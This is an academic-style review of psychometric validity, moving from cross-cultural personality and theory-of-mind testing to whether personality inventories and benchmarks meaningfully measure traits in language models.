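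Two broad dimensions, which Gurven and colleagues called prosociality and industriousness, accounted for most of the pattern. "Talkative" and "reserved" both counted towards prosociality. The researchers suspect that people took "reserved" to mean modest, a quality the Tsimane admire.

The researchers tried several ways to recover the Big Five. Removing the reverse-keyed items raised the congruence to 0.76. Correcting for a general tendency to agree did not help, and neither did restricting the analysis to people who had been to school or spoke Spanish, though these people mostly lived much like their neighbours. When 430 adults rated their spouses instead of themselves, the congruence was only 0.56.

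After each session, the interviewer rated how shy the person had seemed. Extraversion scores had a correlation of −0.58 with these ratings, but this comparison with behaviour is weak evidence that the extraversion items worked. The ratings evidently weren't specific to extraversion, since they also correlated with openness (−0.51), agreeableness (−0.50) and conscientiousness (−0.43). They also weren't independent of the test, because the interviewer had just heard everyone's answers.

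Van der Linden, Dunkel and colleagues (2018), in *How Universal Is the General Factor of Personality?*, interpreted the Tsimane data differently. They found a single general factor, which they took to be social effectiveness and believe is universal. Gurven and von Rueden co-wrote that paper too. Factor analysis can show which answers go together, but researchers still have to decide how many traits to count and what to call them.

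### Interviews and websites in the same countries

Gurven and colleagues could not tell whether the Tsimane have a different personality structure or whether the questionnaire worked badly with them. In *Challenges to capture the big five personality traits in non-WEIRD populations*, Laajaj, Macours and colleagues (2019) found a way to partly separate these possibilities. (WEIRD stands for western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.) They collected data from 94,751 people in 29 surveys, mostly face-to-face, in 23 low- and middle-income countries. They then compared answers from 23 of the surveys with those of 198,356 people from 14 countries who had filled in the same questionnaire on a website, using the 15 items common to all the data sets.

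| | Surveys | Website |
|---|---|---|
| Average congruence with American data | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Data sets in which all 15 items grouped as intended | 2 of 23 | 10 of 14 |
| Average correlation between items for the same trait | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| Average correlation between items for different traits | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Laajaj and colleagues concluded that culture was unlikely to be the main reason for the poor survey results, because the Big Five appeared in website data from the same countries. This is reasonable, but the two groups were very different. The website's visitors had chosen to take a personality test in English, Spanish, German or Dutch, and 81% had been to college, compared with 25% in the main set of surveys. Education alone doesn't explain the gap, because the congruence was 0.73 even among people in those surveys with some college education. The visitors may also have been more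 interested in the questions, or more used to thinking about themselves in such terms.

The interviewers also affected the results. In Kenya, where the researchers assigned interviewers at random, the interviewer explained 9% of the variation in personality scores, compared with 3% in Colombia. The researchers also ran an experiment with 330 Colombian farmers, in which some answered an interviewer and others filled in the form themselves. The written answers fitted the Big Five slightly better, but the differences were not statistically significant and the fit was still worse than on the website.

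Conscientiousness predicts earnings in American studies, but it did not significantly predict income in 10 of the 14 countries where Laajaj and colleagues checked. The scores may not have been measuring conscientiousness, since its items grouped with the wrong trait more often than those of any other trait. Poor measurement could therefore lead an economist to conclude wrongly that being organised and hard-working doesn't pay in poorer countries.

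### Different ways to pass a false-belief test

Two people can also give the same right answer on a capability test for different reasons, which is another problem. In 1985, Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith gave the Sally-Anne test to 20 autistic children, and 16 failed. Most of the children with Down syndrome and most of the younger, typically developing children passed. The researchers concluded that autistic children specifically lack a theory of mind.

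But four of the autistic children had passed, and later studies found many more who did. In 1995, Francesca Happé pooled several studies and found that typically developing children had a 50% chance of passing once their language reached the level of an average four-year-old, while autistic children needed the level of an average nine-year-old to have the same chance. Some researchers suggested that autistic people who passed were "hacking out" the answer by verbal reasoning, while other people understood Sally's belief more directly.

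Deaf children also tend to pass false-belief tests later than hearing children, but those who learn sign language from deaf parents generally do about as well as hearing children. The delay is mostly among deaf children with hearing parents, and these children often start to sign late. So deafness itself can't be the cause. One explanation is that the test requires language late signers haven't yet learned, in which case they may fail even if they understand beliefs. Another is that children learn about beliefs through conversation and late signers have had less of it, in which case the test may be measuring a real delay. Late signers also have difficulty with picture versions that use few words, which supports the second explanation, though children still have to understand the instructions.

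Gernsbacher and Yergeau (2019), in *Empirical Failures of the Claim*, cite studies in which comprehension of spoken language predicts nearly half the variation in false-belief performance and vocabulary predicts nearly three-quarters. Vocabulary also predicts performance better than being autistic does.

They also reject the "hacking out" explanation, arguing that it would be strange for autistic people to rely on language when they have communication difficulties on average. But the autistic people who pass tend to have better language than those who fail, which weakens this objection. Their criticism of how researchers tested the theory is more convincing. Many researchers counted failures as evidence that autistic people lacked a theory of mind, but responded to passes by suggesting a compensating strategy or designing a harder test, so no score could count against the theory.

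Gernsbacher and Yergeau also report that several early findings failed to replicate. In one early study, autistic children were 1.71 standard deviations worse than typically developing children at arranging pictures into a story about what a character intended. The combined difference in four later replications was 0.04. On the Strange Stories task, which asks people to explain lies, jokes and misunderstandings, the combined difference in the replications was 0.23, with a 99.9% confidence interval from 0.48 worse to 0.02 better, so a moderate difference is still possible.

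It isn't clear that the various tests measure one ability in anybody. Across 27 samples, scores on Strange Stories had an average correlation of 0.09 with scores on a test of identifying emotions from photographs of eyes. Unreliable tests, or tests that nearly everyone passes, can have low correlations even if they measure the same ability, but 0.09 is very low for two tests that researchers often treat as interchangeable.

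Other researchers still defend the theory. *The “Reading the Mind in the Eyes” Test* calls a deficit in theory of mind a "parsimonious" explanation of autistic people's social difficulties. *Beyond the Core-Deficit Hypothesis in Developmental Disorders* raises doubts, citing research suggesting that autistic people may have trouble understanding other people's thoughts only when those people aren't autistic. If so, their scores would depend on whose thoughts they are asked to infer.

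Testing the "hacking out" idea requires a situation in which verbal reasoning and direct understanding would lead to different behaviour. Some researchers have tried measuring where people look before anyone asks them a question, since people then have less time to reason in words. But according to Gernsbacher and Yergeau, such measures have been difficult to replicate.

### Whether comparison requires invariance

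If researchers could compare groups only when a test was fully invariant across them, they would have to give up many international comparisons. Some methodologists accept this. Maassen, D'Urso and colleagues write in *The Dire Disregard of Measurement Invariance Testing in Psychological Science* that comparisons of group averages are meaningful and unbiased only if the scale is invariant.

Christian Welzel and colleagues disagreed in a 2021 paper on comparing values across countries, calling failures of invariance "inconclusive and inconsequential". They argued, among other things, that a score for values doesn't have to reflect a single underlying trait. It can be formative, meaning that researchers define it as a combination of parts, much as a price index combines the prices of bread, rent and fuel. Those prices needn't rise and fall together, so it would make little sense to demand equal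 factor loadings. Welzel's team also proposed judging a measure by whether countries' scores relate to other things, such as democracy, as theory predicts.

Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023) replied in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* that several of these arguments were conceptually and statistically wrong. They also pointed out that checking scores against outside facts already assumes that the scores are comparable. If people in every country valued freedom equally, but people in richer countries chose higher numbers on any questionnaire, average scores would rise with wealth. A researcher who expected richer countries to value freedom more would take this as confirmation, although the difference came entirely from how people use the scale.

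Some psychometricians have a more technical objection to requiring invariance. They argue that a difference between groups can have a well-defined average even if it varies from item to item, just as a drug can have a well-defined average effect even if it helps some patients more than others. Suppose two groups give the same average answers to three items and differ by 0.8 points on a fourth. The average difference is 0.2 points if all four items count, and zero if a researcher excludes the fourth as biased. Statistical methods can't determine which result is right, because the fourth item could be biased or could be the only one that picks up a real difference, in which case removing it might remove part of what the test was supposed to measure.

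In 2024, David Funder and Gwendolyn Gardiner raised a practical objection, arguing that the routine demand for invariance discourages useful research across cultures. *The Mismeasure of Culture* (2025) argues that invariance is "rarely appropriate" for comparative research in psychology and describes researchers as frustrated with the strict standards. *A Causal Framework for the Comparability of Latent Variables* (2024) points out that invariance tests also don't explain their own results. Gurven and colleagues, for example, couldn't have learned from such a test that "reserved" might mean "modest" to the Tsimane.

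The critics are right that a failed test doesn't make a comparison worthless. If all four items count, the groups do differ by an average of 0.2 points on that questionnaire. But researchers usually want to say more, such as that one group is more agreeable than another, and for that they need some reason to think the item differences come from agreeableness.

### When the second group is not human

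The price-index argument works quite well for exams taken by language models. If a model answers 88% of a list of chemistry questions correctly, the figure describes its performance on that list, whether or not the questions measure the same ability in models and students. It doesn't show that the model could do what a student who scored 88% could do in a laboratory. The argument is less useful for questionnaires, since few people care how often a model agrees with a list of statements unless that agreement is related to something else it does.

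The critics' case also depends on researchers already knowing that people have personalities. The Tsimane described one another as cheerful, lazy or easily annoyed, and recognised that these traits last, before anyone gave them a questionnaire. When the Big Five fitted their answers badly, researchers had no reason to doubt that the Tsimane have personalities, but whether language models have them is still an open question.

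The objection to outside checks also applies to language models, but it doesn't rule out every use of a score. If models with higher agreeableness scores consistently treat users more kindly, the scores are useful for choosing between models, even if a 4.5 means something else in a person. This use only requires the test to work similarly across models. Claiming that a model is more agreeable than 90% of people requires the test to work similarly in models and people, and new norms can't make it do so, just as they couldn't for job applicants.

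The effect of testing conditions is easier to study in language models than in people. Laajaj and colleagues had to compare different farmers, because a farmer who had already answered an interviewer might remember the questions when filling in the form. A tester can give the same model the same items in two formats, with no memory carried over from the first attempt. If the scores change substantially, the difference can't come from culture, education or who volunteered.

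In the autism research, weak language was often a plausible reason for failing. That explanation is much less plausible for a model that writes fluently, but the model's skill with language gives it more ways to pass without reasoning about beliefs. It would still be a mistake to assume that a model that passes has used one of them. If a researcher treats every failure as proof that a model lacks theory of mind and every success as a trick, no result could refute the claim that models lack it, which is the same problem Gernsbacher and Yergeau found in the theory they criticised.

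## Whether a model can have the trait at all, and which claims need which evidence

Researchers who believe that models have human traits can also make claims that no result could refute. Sühr and colleagues describe a typical study, in which a researcher gives a Big Five inventory to a model, finds no significant difference between its average scores and people's, and concludes that its personality is humanlike. But human averages are close to the middle of the scale, so a program that gives the same answer to every item will also look fairly human, as long as half the items are reverse-keyed. And if the model's scores had been far from the human average, the researcher could have said it had an unusual personality.

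### The ontological error

In a paper first published in July 2025 and revised in May 2026, Sühr and colleagues call conclusions like this one an ontological error, a mistake about what exists. They give two reasons.

Giving a human personality test to a model raises two problems. The first, population mismatch, is that the loadings and other numbers behind a score come from samples of people, not models. The second, construct mismatch, is that the traits themselves may not suit models, which could remain true even if the numbers turned out to be similar. Psychologists define personality through differences in how people think, feel and behave, and the Big Five summarise patterns they found among people, who have bodies and social lives. If the behaviour of models follows other patterns, other traits will describe it better. Sühr and colleagues suggest that anxiety and trust may be meaningless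 for models, and that models may have traits worth measuring that don't apply to people.

The usual way to fix population mismatch is to collect answers from models and estimate the numbers again. Construct mismatch is harder to fix, but the argument for it is conditional, and Sühr and colleagues accept that nobody can prove that models lack personality. They have therefore shown only that the typical study doesn't justify its conclusion, which is a weaker result than the name "ontological error" suggests.

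They also ask for studies that put the trait claim in what the psychologist Paul Meehl called "grave danger", meaning that the claim would probably fail the test if it were false. Their cautionary example comes from image recognition, where researchers mapped the parts of a picture that a neural network seemed to rely on. The maps looked convincing until other researchers got similar ones from networks with random settings, which had learned nothing. A personality researcher could run the same kind of check by giving the inventory to a program that always agrees. A riskier prediction would be that models with high agreeableness scores concede more in a negotiation than models with low scores, when the prompt doesn't mention personality.

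### Whether validity requires the trait to exist

Sühr and colleagues take their definition of validity from *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004). A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. Borsboom had worked out the idea in his dissertation, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement* (2003), where he separates validity from validation. He treats validity as a fact about the test, whether it measures the attribute, and validation as the research people do to find out.

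Suppose thirty language models get different scores on an agreeableness test. The models may differ in agreeableness, and this may cause the differences in their answers. Or developers may have trained some of them more heavily to describe themselves as warm and helpful. On Borsboom's definition, the test is valid only in the first case, however strongly the scores correlate with other things.

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, argued instead that a construct gets its meaning from a nomological network, a set of laws that connect it to other constructs and to things people can observe. A test has construct validity to the extent that its scores behave as the network predicts. In their example, scores on a test correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. That alone doesn't show what the test measures.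 But the scores also correlate 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense the student is, and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale. They have almost no correlation with social class or career aims, which counts against the idea that the test measures academic ambition. Together these results give good reason to say the test measures proneness to anxiety. Even then, Cronbach and Meehl write, the construct is "at best adopted, never demonstrated to be 'correct'".

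Borsboom objects that on this account a test could be a valid measure of an attitude even if attitudes did not exist. He also thinks psychology's networks are too loose to single out one trait. If intelligence is whatever goes with more general knowledge and less crime, years of schooling might qualify. Cronbach and Meehl knew the networks were vague but thought further research would make them more precise.

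The two accounts agree that the program that copies out a stranger's completed questionnaire gets a meaningless extraversion score, since no extraversion produced it and it predicts nothing. They disagree about a model whose scores predict everything that a person's would. Cronbach and Meehl could adopt the construct for that model, whereas Borsboom would still want to know whether the trait produced the scores.

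In practice, both accounts lead researchers to examine how answers are produced. Borsboom and his co-authors want validation to focus on the processes that connect the attribute to the score. Cronbach and Meehl had already recommended watching people take the test, since a maths test measures something besides maths if students mostly misread the questions. They also discussed coaching, which supports the test if it improves a pupil's schoolwork as well as the score, but shows that the test is a poor measure if it improves only the score.

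Language models are well suited to this kind of experiment. A researcher could train a model to be more cooperative, using examples that contain no self-descriptions, and then repeat the questionnaire. A higher agreeableness score would be evidence that the model's cooperative behaviour and its answers have a common source. Training a model to call itself agreeable would also raise the score, but that rise would be very little evidence of a common source.

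Psychologists often skip this evidence for people too, but that doesn't strengthen the case for models. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, complains that few researchers follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice and that the construct validity of many popular measures is therefore unknown. Good evidence can also take a long time to gather. Sühr and colleagues point out that psychologists needed decades of experiments to establish that working memory is distinct from short-term memory. If nobody knows what a questionnaire measures in people, it is even less clear what it means to say it measures the same thing in a model.

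### Defining a trait by what it does

Many philosophers think a state counts as a belief or a fear because of its causes and effects, whatever it is made of. On this view, called functionalism, a model could be agreeable if something in it had the same causes and effects as agreeableness has in people. Temperature is a good precedent. Cronbach and Meehl note that physicists speak of the temperature of both the sun and a gas in a laboratory because both fit the same theory, although the two are measured in completely different ways.

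Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, add that if the definition of an ability includes its biological machinery, then computers lack the ability by definition and there is nothing left to investigate. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, reject the related argument that a system trained only to predict text can't have cognition. They think a simple training goal doesn't settle what a model has to learn to meet it.

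This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a trait needs a human body because psychologists discovered it in humans. It doesn't show that any model has the trait, because researchers still have to say what the trait does and check that something in the model does it. It is fairly clear what reasoning about beliefs does. A respondent with this ability can work out what a character will do from what the character has seen, including in unfamiliar stories.

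Whether a model can have the trait is harder to settle for personality. Agreeable people give something up to help others, and it isn't obvious what a chatbot gives up by helping. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, argues that human anxiety presupposes an experience of time, a lasting self and a body that threats can harm, none of which anyone has established in current models. A functionalist could reply that the important part of anxiety is watching for threats and avoiding them, which a model might do. The disagreement is then about how much of the human pattern must be present for something to count as anxiety. If very little must be, Borsboom's complaint about loose networks applies again, because many different things will fit.

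### Different mistakes and different methods

Millière and Rathkopf think that researchers who guard against seeing human qualities in models often make the opposite mistake. They distinguish competence, what a system can do under ideal conditions, from performance, what it does on a given occasion. Psychologists know that a student may fail an exam because of nerves, but they argue that people who study models tend to assume that a model that fails a task lacks the ability to do it. Millière and Rathkopf call this auxiliary oversight.

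One study tested how well people and models could make a verb agree with a distant subject in sentences with several clauses nested inside one another. People did better, but they had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received none. When another researcher, Andrew Lampinen, put a few worked examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting.

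In another case, the obstacle was too little computation. An experimental model had to fill the blank in a sentence about someone who made lamps from glow sticks in jars and "had to get larger jars because the ___ were too big". It favoured "jars" after a few internal steps, but switched to the correct answer, "glow sticks", when given more.

These two explanations are convincing because removing the obstacle changed the result. Others are still disputed. Models do well on puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?", but worse when the alphabet is scrambled. One team concluded that the models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Another replied that the scrambled version requires counting, which models do poorly. If so, a model with a counting tool should do well on the scrambled version too. Without a check like this, a defender could blame every failure on some obstacle,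 and the claim that the model has the ability would be impossible to refute.

Millière and Rathkopf also criticise what they call mechanistic chauvinism, the assumption that a method unlike the human one can't be real competence. A model that has learned a general procedure for addition can add, even if no human uses that procedure, whereas a model that only looks up memorised sums can't, since it will fail on a sum it hasn't seen.

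They are right about addition, because anyone can check the answers to new sums, but a questionnaire has no right answers. A model might have a general method for answering personality items, such as choosing whatever a polite assistant would choose, and this would not by itself make it agreeable. Even on exams, a competent model's scores may not be comparable with people's, because people and models may find different questions hard.

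Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, list evaluating models on benchmarks meant for people among five human-centred assumptions that are often useful but may be holding research back. Millière and Rathkopf would accept part of this. They treat human abilities as a starting template and expect researchers to revise it, perhaps until the categories no longer resemble human ones. Sühr and colleagues also want concepts designed for models. The practical disagreement is mostly about whether human tests are a sensible place to start.

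### Scores that are merely useful

Cronbach and Meehl give the example of an employer who uses a block-arranging test to choose workers. The employer is interested in the score only because it may predict something else, such as an outcome at work, and the right evidence is then a correlation between the score and that outcome. A company could use agreeableness scores in the same way to choose a chatbot.

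Borsboom refuses to call this validity. He remarks that a well-known intelligence test comes in a big, heavy box that is very useful for hitting people on the head. He also points out that a microphone doesn't measure light, even though the loudness of thunder and the brightness of lightning may correlate perfectly because both depend on the size of the electrical discharge and how far away it is.

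The distinction matters in practice when conditions change. Suppose agreeableness scores predict kindness to users because developers have so far trained for both together. If a new developer trains its models only to sound kind in questionnaires, the scores will not predict how kindly those models treat users. Cronbach and Meehl point out that a counsellor who has to forecast how someone will behave in an unfamiliar situation needs to know what the test measures, because nobody has studied how scores relate to behaviour in that situation. The same is true of anyone who wants to know how a chatbot will behave in a job that no chatbot has done.

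### Rankings without a trait

Many people who run AI benchmarks don't claim to measure a trait. In *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt argues that the main scientific product of benchmarks is the ranking of models, and that scores don't carry over from one dataset to another. In image recognition, for example, models ranked in largely the same order on a small set of tiny pictures as on ImageNet, a much larger collection, and on many other datasets.

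But he adds that this stability hasn't extended to language-model benchmarks that combine many tasks. One reason is that developers train on different text, so a weaker model may rank higher because its training text prepared it better for the test. Another is that a combined ranking depends on how the benchmark weights its parts. Sühr and colleagues note that MMLU, a popular multiple-choice benchmark, has 303 chemistry questions and 1,763 law questions. Suppose one model gets 90% of the law questions and 50% of the chemistry questions right, and another gets 80% and 90%. The first model wins by 84% to 81% if every question counts equally, but loses by 70% to 85% if the two subjects count equally.

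Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tried to remove the effect of cramming by training every model on the same practice material for each benchmark before testing it. They used 61 models and 24 benchmarks, and compared rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance. The average tau between pairs of benchmarks rose from 0.52 without this training to 0.76 with it. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks put a given pair of models in the same order 88% of the time on average, up from 76%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

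A single dimension also accounted for 86% of the variation in scores instead of 70%. Those figures support Hardt's view that rankings can be made to hold from one benchmark to another. The agreement may be weaker for larger models or other benchmarks, because the models tested had at most 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and the researchers left out six benchmarks, partly because training on them often didn't improve performance.

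The shared dimension was closely related to how much computation developers had used to train the models. It might be a general ability that grows with computation, or it might reflect little more than the amount of computation. Sühr and colleagues warn about this with a hypothetical example. The makers of a new benchmark say it measures general intelligence because its scores correlate with those of older benchmarks, but if the older benchmarks measured something else, the new one does too.

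Equal preparation can't make it possible to rank people and models together, because nobody can train a person and a model in the same way. It doesn't help with questionnaires either, since training a model on a set of chosen answers would determine its score. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) state in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* that a benchmark score by itself measures at best performance on one dataset and one learning problem. Many benchmark makers claim more than this with little evidence. Bean, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading AI conferences and found that very few offered a rigorous evaluation of capabilities.

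### Matching the evidence to the claim

The psychologist Zhicheng Lin has tried to turn these arguments into rules for research. His dual-validity framework, first released in June 2025, combines two questions that psychologists usually treat separately. One is whether a score measures the construct, and the other is whether an experiment shows that one thing caused another. Researchers often have to use the same answer from a language model for both purposes. Lin cites a study of moral dilemmas in which relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' preferences. A researcher who changed the labels along with the moral content could easily mistake the effect of the labels for an effect of the content.

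Lin's framework requires more evidence for stronger claims. A researcher who uses a model to sort text into categories may need to show only that it is accurate and consistent. Lin distinguishes this use from describing the model's own behaviour, using it to simulate human answers, and treating it as a theory of how human minds work. He also recommends computational analogs, which are constructs that keep the theoretical role of a human trait but drop whatever assumes a human respondent. This is sensible, but once a researcher has rewritten the test items, the human norms for the original items no longer apply.

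Lin's companion paper, *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2026, first released in July 2025), sets out six stages. Researchers decide what they want to claim, validate the instrument, design the experiment, record exactly how they ran it, analyse the answers without treating repeated runs as independent, and keep their conclusions within what they tested. Before comparing human and model scores directly, they need scalar invariance or, for ratings such as 1 to 5, threshold invariance. Threshold invariance means that people and models move from one answer option to the next at the same trait levels.

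Lin's requirement of internal consistency whenever the model is the object of study is debatable. Cronbach and Meehl warned that high consistency can lower validity and that it supports a test only if the theory of the trait predicts it. The steps also don't build on one another as neatly as the framework suggests. Lin's checklist requires evidence about how answers arise when researchers describe a model's traits, but only recommends it when they use the model to simulate people. That exception is reasonable, since a table of past survey results can predict how a population will answer without having any opinions.

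Lin takes his kinds of measurement evidence from the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014). Three American associations of educational researchers, psychologists and measurement specialists publish it jointly, and Bandalos (2018), in *Measurement Theory and Applications for the Social Sciences*, describes it as one of the most authoritative sources in the field. The Standards treat validity as support for a particular interpretation of scores, not as a fixed property of a test, so the same exam result can support one claim and fail to support another. They recognise five kinds of evidence:

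- Content: whether the items cover the subject or trait.
- Response processes: how respondents arrive at their answers.
- Internal structure: whether the items relate to one another as the theory predicts.
- Relations to other variables: whether scores go with other tests and behaviour as they should.
- Consequences: what happens when people use the scores.

Evidence about consequences matters whenever somebody acts on a score, whatever the claim. Sühr and colleagues worry that reports of models passing the bar exam encourage misplaced trust, and mention that an American judge penalised three lawyers for citing cases that AI had invented. The example shows that such trust can be harmful, but not that the exam results caused the lawyers' trust.

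The table lists five claims about language models, roughly from weakest to strongest, and applies the other four kinds of evidence to them. A researcher doesn't have to establish the claims in order. For example, a model might be agreeable in the human sense even if a human questionnaire measured its agreeableness badly, but the evidence would then have to come from another source.

| Claim | Example | Main evidence needed |
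|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on these items | "The model answered 88% of these chemistry questions correctly." | A correct answer key and a record of the testing conditions. Content evidence only if the questions are supposed to represent chemistry as a whole. |
| Ranking of models | "Model A is better at chemistry than model B." | Content: a defensible mix of questions. Response processes: neither model gained more from having seen the questions. Internal structure: the items work alike across models. Relations: the order holds on other chemistry tests. |
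| Prediction of other behaviour | "Models with higher agreeableness scores treat users more kindly." | Relations: scores predict the criterion behaviour in new models and under the conditions of use. |
| Comparison with human norms | "The model is more agreeable than 90% of adults." | Content: the items make sense for both. Response processes: comparable testing conditions. Internal structure: scalar or threshold invariance between people and models, or, for exams, no serious DIF, with anchor items that work alike in both. |
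| Attribution of the human trait | "The model is agreeable in the sense that people are." | Content: a definition of the trait that doesn't decide the matter in advance. Response processes: experiments showing that the trait produces the answers. Internal structure: the pattern that the theory of the trait predicts. Relations: risky predictions that succeed across many situations. |

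## Personality inventories: whether the human factors appear in models

Internal structure is the easiest kind of evidence to collect about a personality inventory, since researchers need only the answers of many respondents. In human studies each person is one respondent, but researchers who study language models have to decide what counts as one, and they have used three different definitions.

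### Models, runs and personas

| One respondent is | Respondents differ because of | A factor would describe |
|---|---|---|
| A model | Training text, tuning and size | How models differ from one another |
| A repeated run of one model | Chance in the choice of words, or small changes to the prompt | How one model's answers fluctuate |
| A persona that a model plays | The descriptions in the prompts | How the model expects people to differ |

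A language model has learned from text by countless people, so its answers to a questionnaire might be like draws from a population, or the model might be more like one average individual. Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, call this the measurement unit problem. The difference matters because, as they point out, nobody can validate a questionnaire on a single individual.

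Factor analysis of repeated runs can miss a trait that a model holds steadily. In the linear factor model, answer = intercept + loading × trait + error. Suppose a model's level of extraversion is perfectly stable. The trait is then the same in every run, and only the error varies. If the tester sends each item in a separate conversation, the errors are unrelated, so the items correlate only by chance. Factor analysis would find no extraversion factor because the model's extraversion doesn't vary between runs.

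If a model answers the whole questionnaire in one conversation, its answers may correlate because it can keep them consistent with its earlier ones. The correlation would then reflect consistency within that conversation, not a lasting trait. Psychologists have a similar problem with people, since the way one person's answers vary from day to day need not match the way people differ from one another.

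A model's scores also vary less across runs than scores vary among people. *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models* (2023) compared human scores on the 44-item Big Five Inventory with a model's scores over many versions of the prompt. The variance among people was 2.7 to 5.4 times as large, depending on the trait.

Treating each model as one respondent avoids this problem, but many models are near-copies of one another. Developers adapt several models from the same original, or train a new model on the output of an existing one (distillation). Suppose a researcher tests 244 models from 49 families of equal size, about five per family. If models in the same family had a correlation of 0.5, the survey formula that reduced 120 chatbot runs to about 11 independent respondents would reduce these 244 models to about 82. Contreras weighted his runs so that each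 model counted once, and his effective sample was only 25.

Personas make a model's answers vary widely, but the variation comes from the prompts. If a prompt describes a shy librarian, the model may answer that she avoids parties and rarely starts conversations, because it has learned what shy people are like. Over hundreds of personas, the extraversion items will then form a factor even if the model has no extraversion of its own.

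Something similar happens when people rate strangers. In 1966, the psychologists Frank Passini and Warren Norman had students rate people they had been with for less than fifteen minutes, without talking. The ratings produced much the same five factors as ratings by people who knew each other well. The students had hardly any behaviour to go on, so the pattern probably came largely from their ideas about which traits go together.

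### Early studies of runs and personas

In 2023, Sühr and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. They first used a 50-item Big Five inventory from the International Personality Item Pool (IPIP), a public collection of questionnaire items, and the models often agreed with both a statement and its opposite. To examine the factor structure, they had each model answer the BFI-2, a 60-item revision of the Big Five Inventory, as 100 different personas. Each persona was a few short statements about a fictional person, such as a vegan who works in marketing and does yoga every day.

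The table shows the results when each item was given in a separate conversation. A CFI of about 0.95 or more is the usual standard for good fit.

| Respondents | Average Cronbach's alpha | CFI, one factor per trait | CFI, three facets per trait | CFI, all five traits together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 personas | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| GPT-3.5 personas | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Llama 2 personas | 0.85 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.29 |
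| People | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.71 |

The human data don't meet the standard either, and with one factor per trait, GPT-4's fit is close to theirs. Dividing each trait into three facets, as the makers of the BFI-2 intended, improves the fit for people but worsens it for GPT-4. Adding a factor for the general tendency to agree brought the human data to roughly acceptable fit, but the software couldn't find a solution for any of the language models. The comparison in the last column is rougher because the human figure comes from the IPIP inventory.

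Alpha gives no hint of these problems, and was even slightly higher for GPT-4's personas than for people.

Sühr and colleagues concluded that the BFI-2 is not measurement invariant between people and these models. They did not run the usual tests of equal loadings and intercepts, because the human factor model fit the language models' answers too poorly to make those tests worthwhile. The poor fit may be partly due to the personas. You can't tell much about whether someone keeps their desk tidy from knowing that they are a vegan who works in marketing, so the models had little information for constructing five separate traits. A hundred questionnaires is also a small sample for a factor analysis of 60 items.

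Peereboom and colleagues collected answers from 365 British adults and from 401 runs each of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, without giving the models personas. They discarded the few runs that didn't answer the questions. The main questionnaire measured the six HEXACO traits, which resemble the Big Five plus honesty-humility, a tendency to be sincere and modest and to avoid exploiting others.

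GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer to some items in every run, which made factor analysis impossible. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the six-factor solution contained impossible correlations above 1, and for GPT-4 the software reached no solution. The six-factor model fitted the human answers only moderately (CFI 0.75), but a more exploratory analysis of those answers recovered most of the expected groups of items, plus a seventh factor. On a second questionnaire, about dark traits, the models' answers shared too little variation to justify any factor analysis.

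Peereboom and colleagues concluded that the questionnaires don't validly measure similar constructs in people and these models, and that the constructs, which they called "cognitive phantoms", may not exist in the models. The results show that a researcher can't treat 400 runs of GPT-4 as 400 people. They are much weaker evidence that the model lacks the traits, since a model with perfectly stable traits might have failed in the same way. The researchers also varied the temperature from run to run. If temperature shifts the answers to several items at once, it could create correlations that have nothing to do with personality.

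Münker (2025), in *Fingerprinting LLMs through Survey Item Factor Correlation*, studied a narrower construct using the Humor Styles Questionnaire, which separates four uses of humour: amusing others, cheering oneself up, mocking people and putting oneself down. The correlation patterns of six language models had little similarity to those of human participants. Different subsamples of the participants closely matched one another, so the mismatch is unlikely to be due to which people were sampled. Münker also used exploratory graph analysis, which treats the items as a network and finds clusters of strongly connected ones. No model's clusters matched the four styles.

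### A test of 244 models

The largest study of differences between models, *Personality Without Persons?* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, July 2026), assessed five Big Five inventories and gave the one with the best content validity to 244 models from 49 families.

Content validity here means that the items describe the trait in a way that makes sense for a language model. The original human items didn't reach sufficient content validity, but versions adapted for language models could. *LLMs Aren't Human* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026), a review published in March, gives "I leave my belongings around" as an example of an item that doesn't apply to models. A model has no belongings, so its answer can't show how tidy it is. Rewriting the item solves that problem, but the human norms then no longer apply.

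Even with a suitable inventory, only 3% of the variance in scores was between models. If the other 97% were all noise that changed from one administration to the next, a single score would have a reliability of 0.03, and a tester would need to average about 75 administrations to reach 0.7. Some of that 97% may instead come from a profile that nearly all models share. Most of the studies in the March review found high openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness and low neuroticism, with mixed results for extraversion. If the shared profile accounts for much of the 97%, models could still differ consistently, but only by small amounts.

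*Decoding Emergent Big Five Traits in Large Language Models* (Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou, 2025) seems to contradict this. Six models took the BFI-2 and differed significantly on four of the five traits. The paper also reports that models clustered by architecture, which suggests that some of the differences were systematic.

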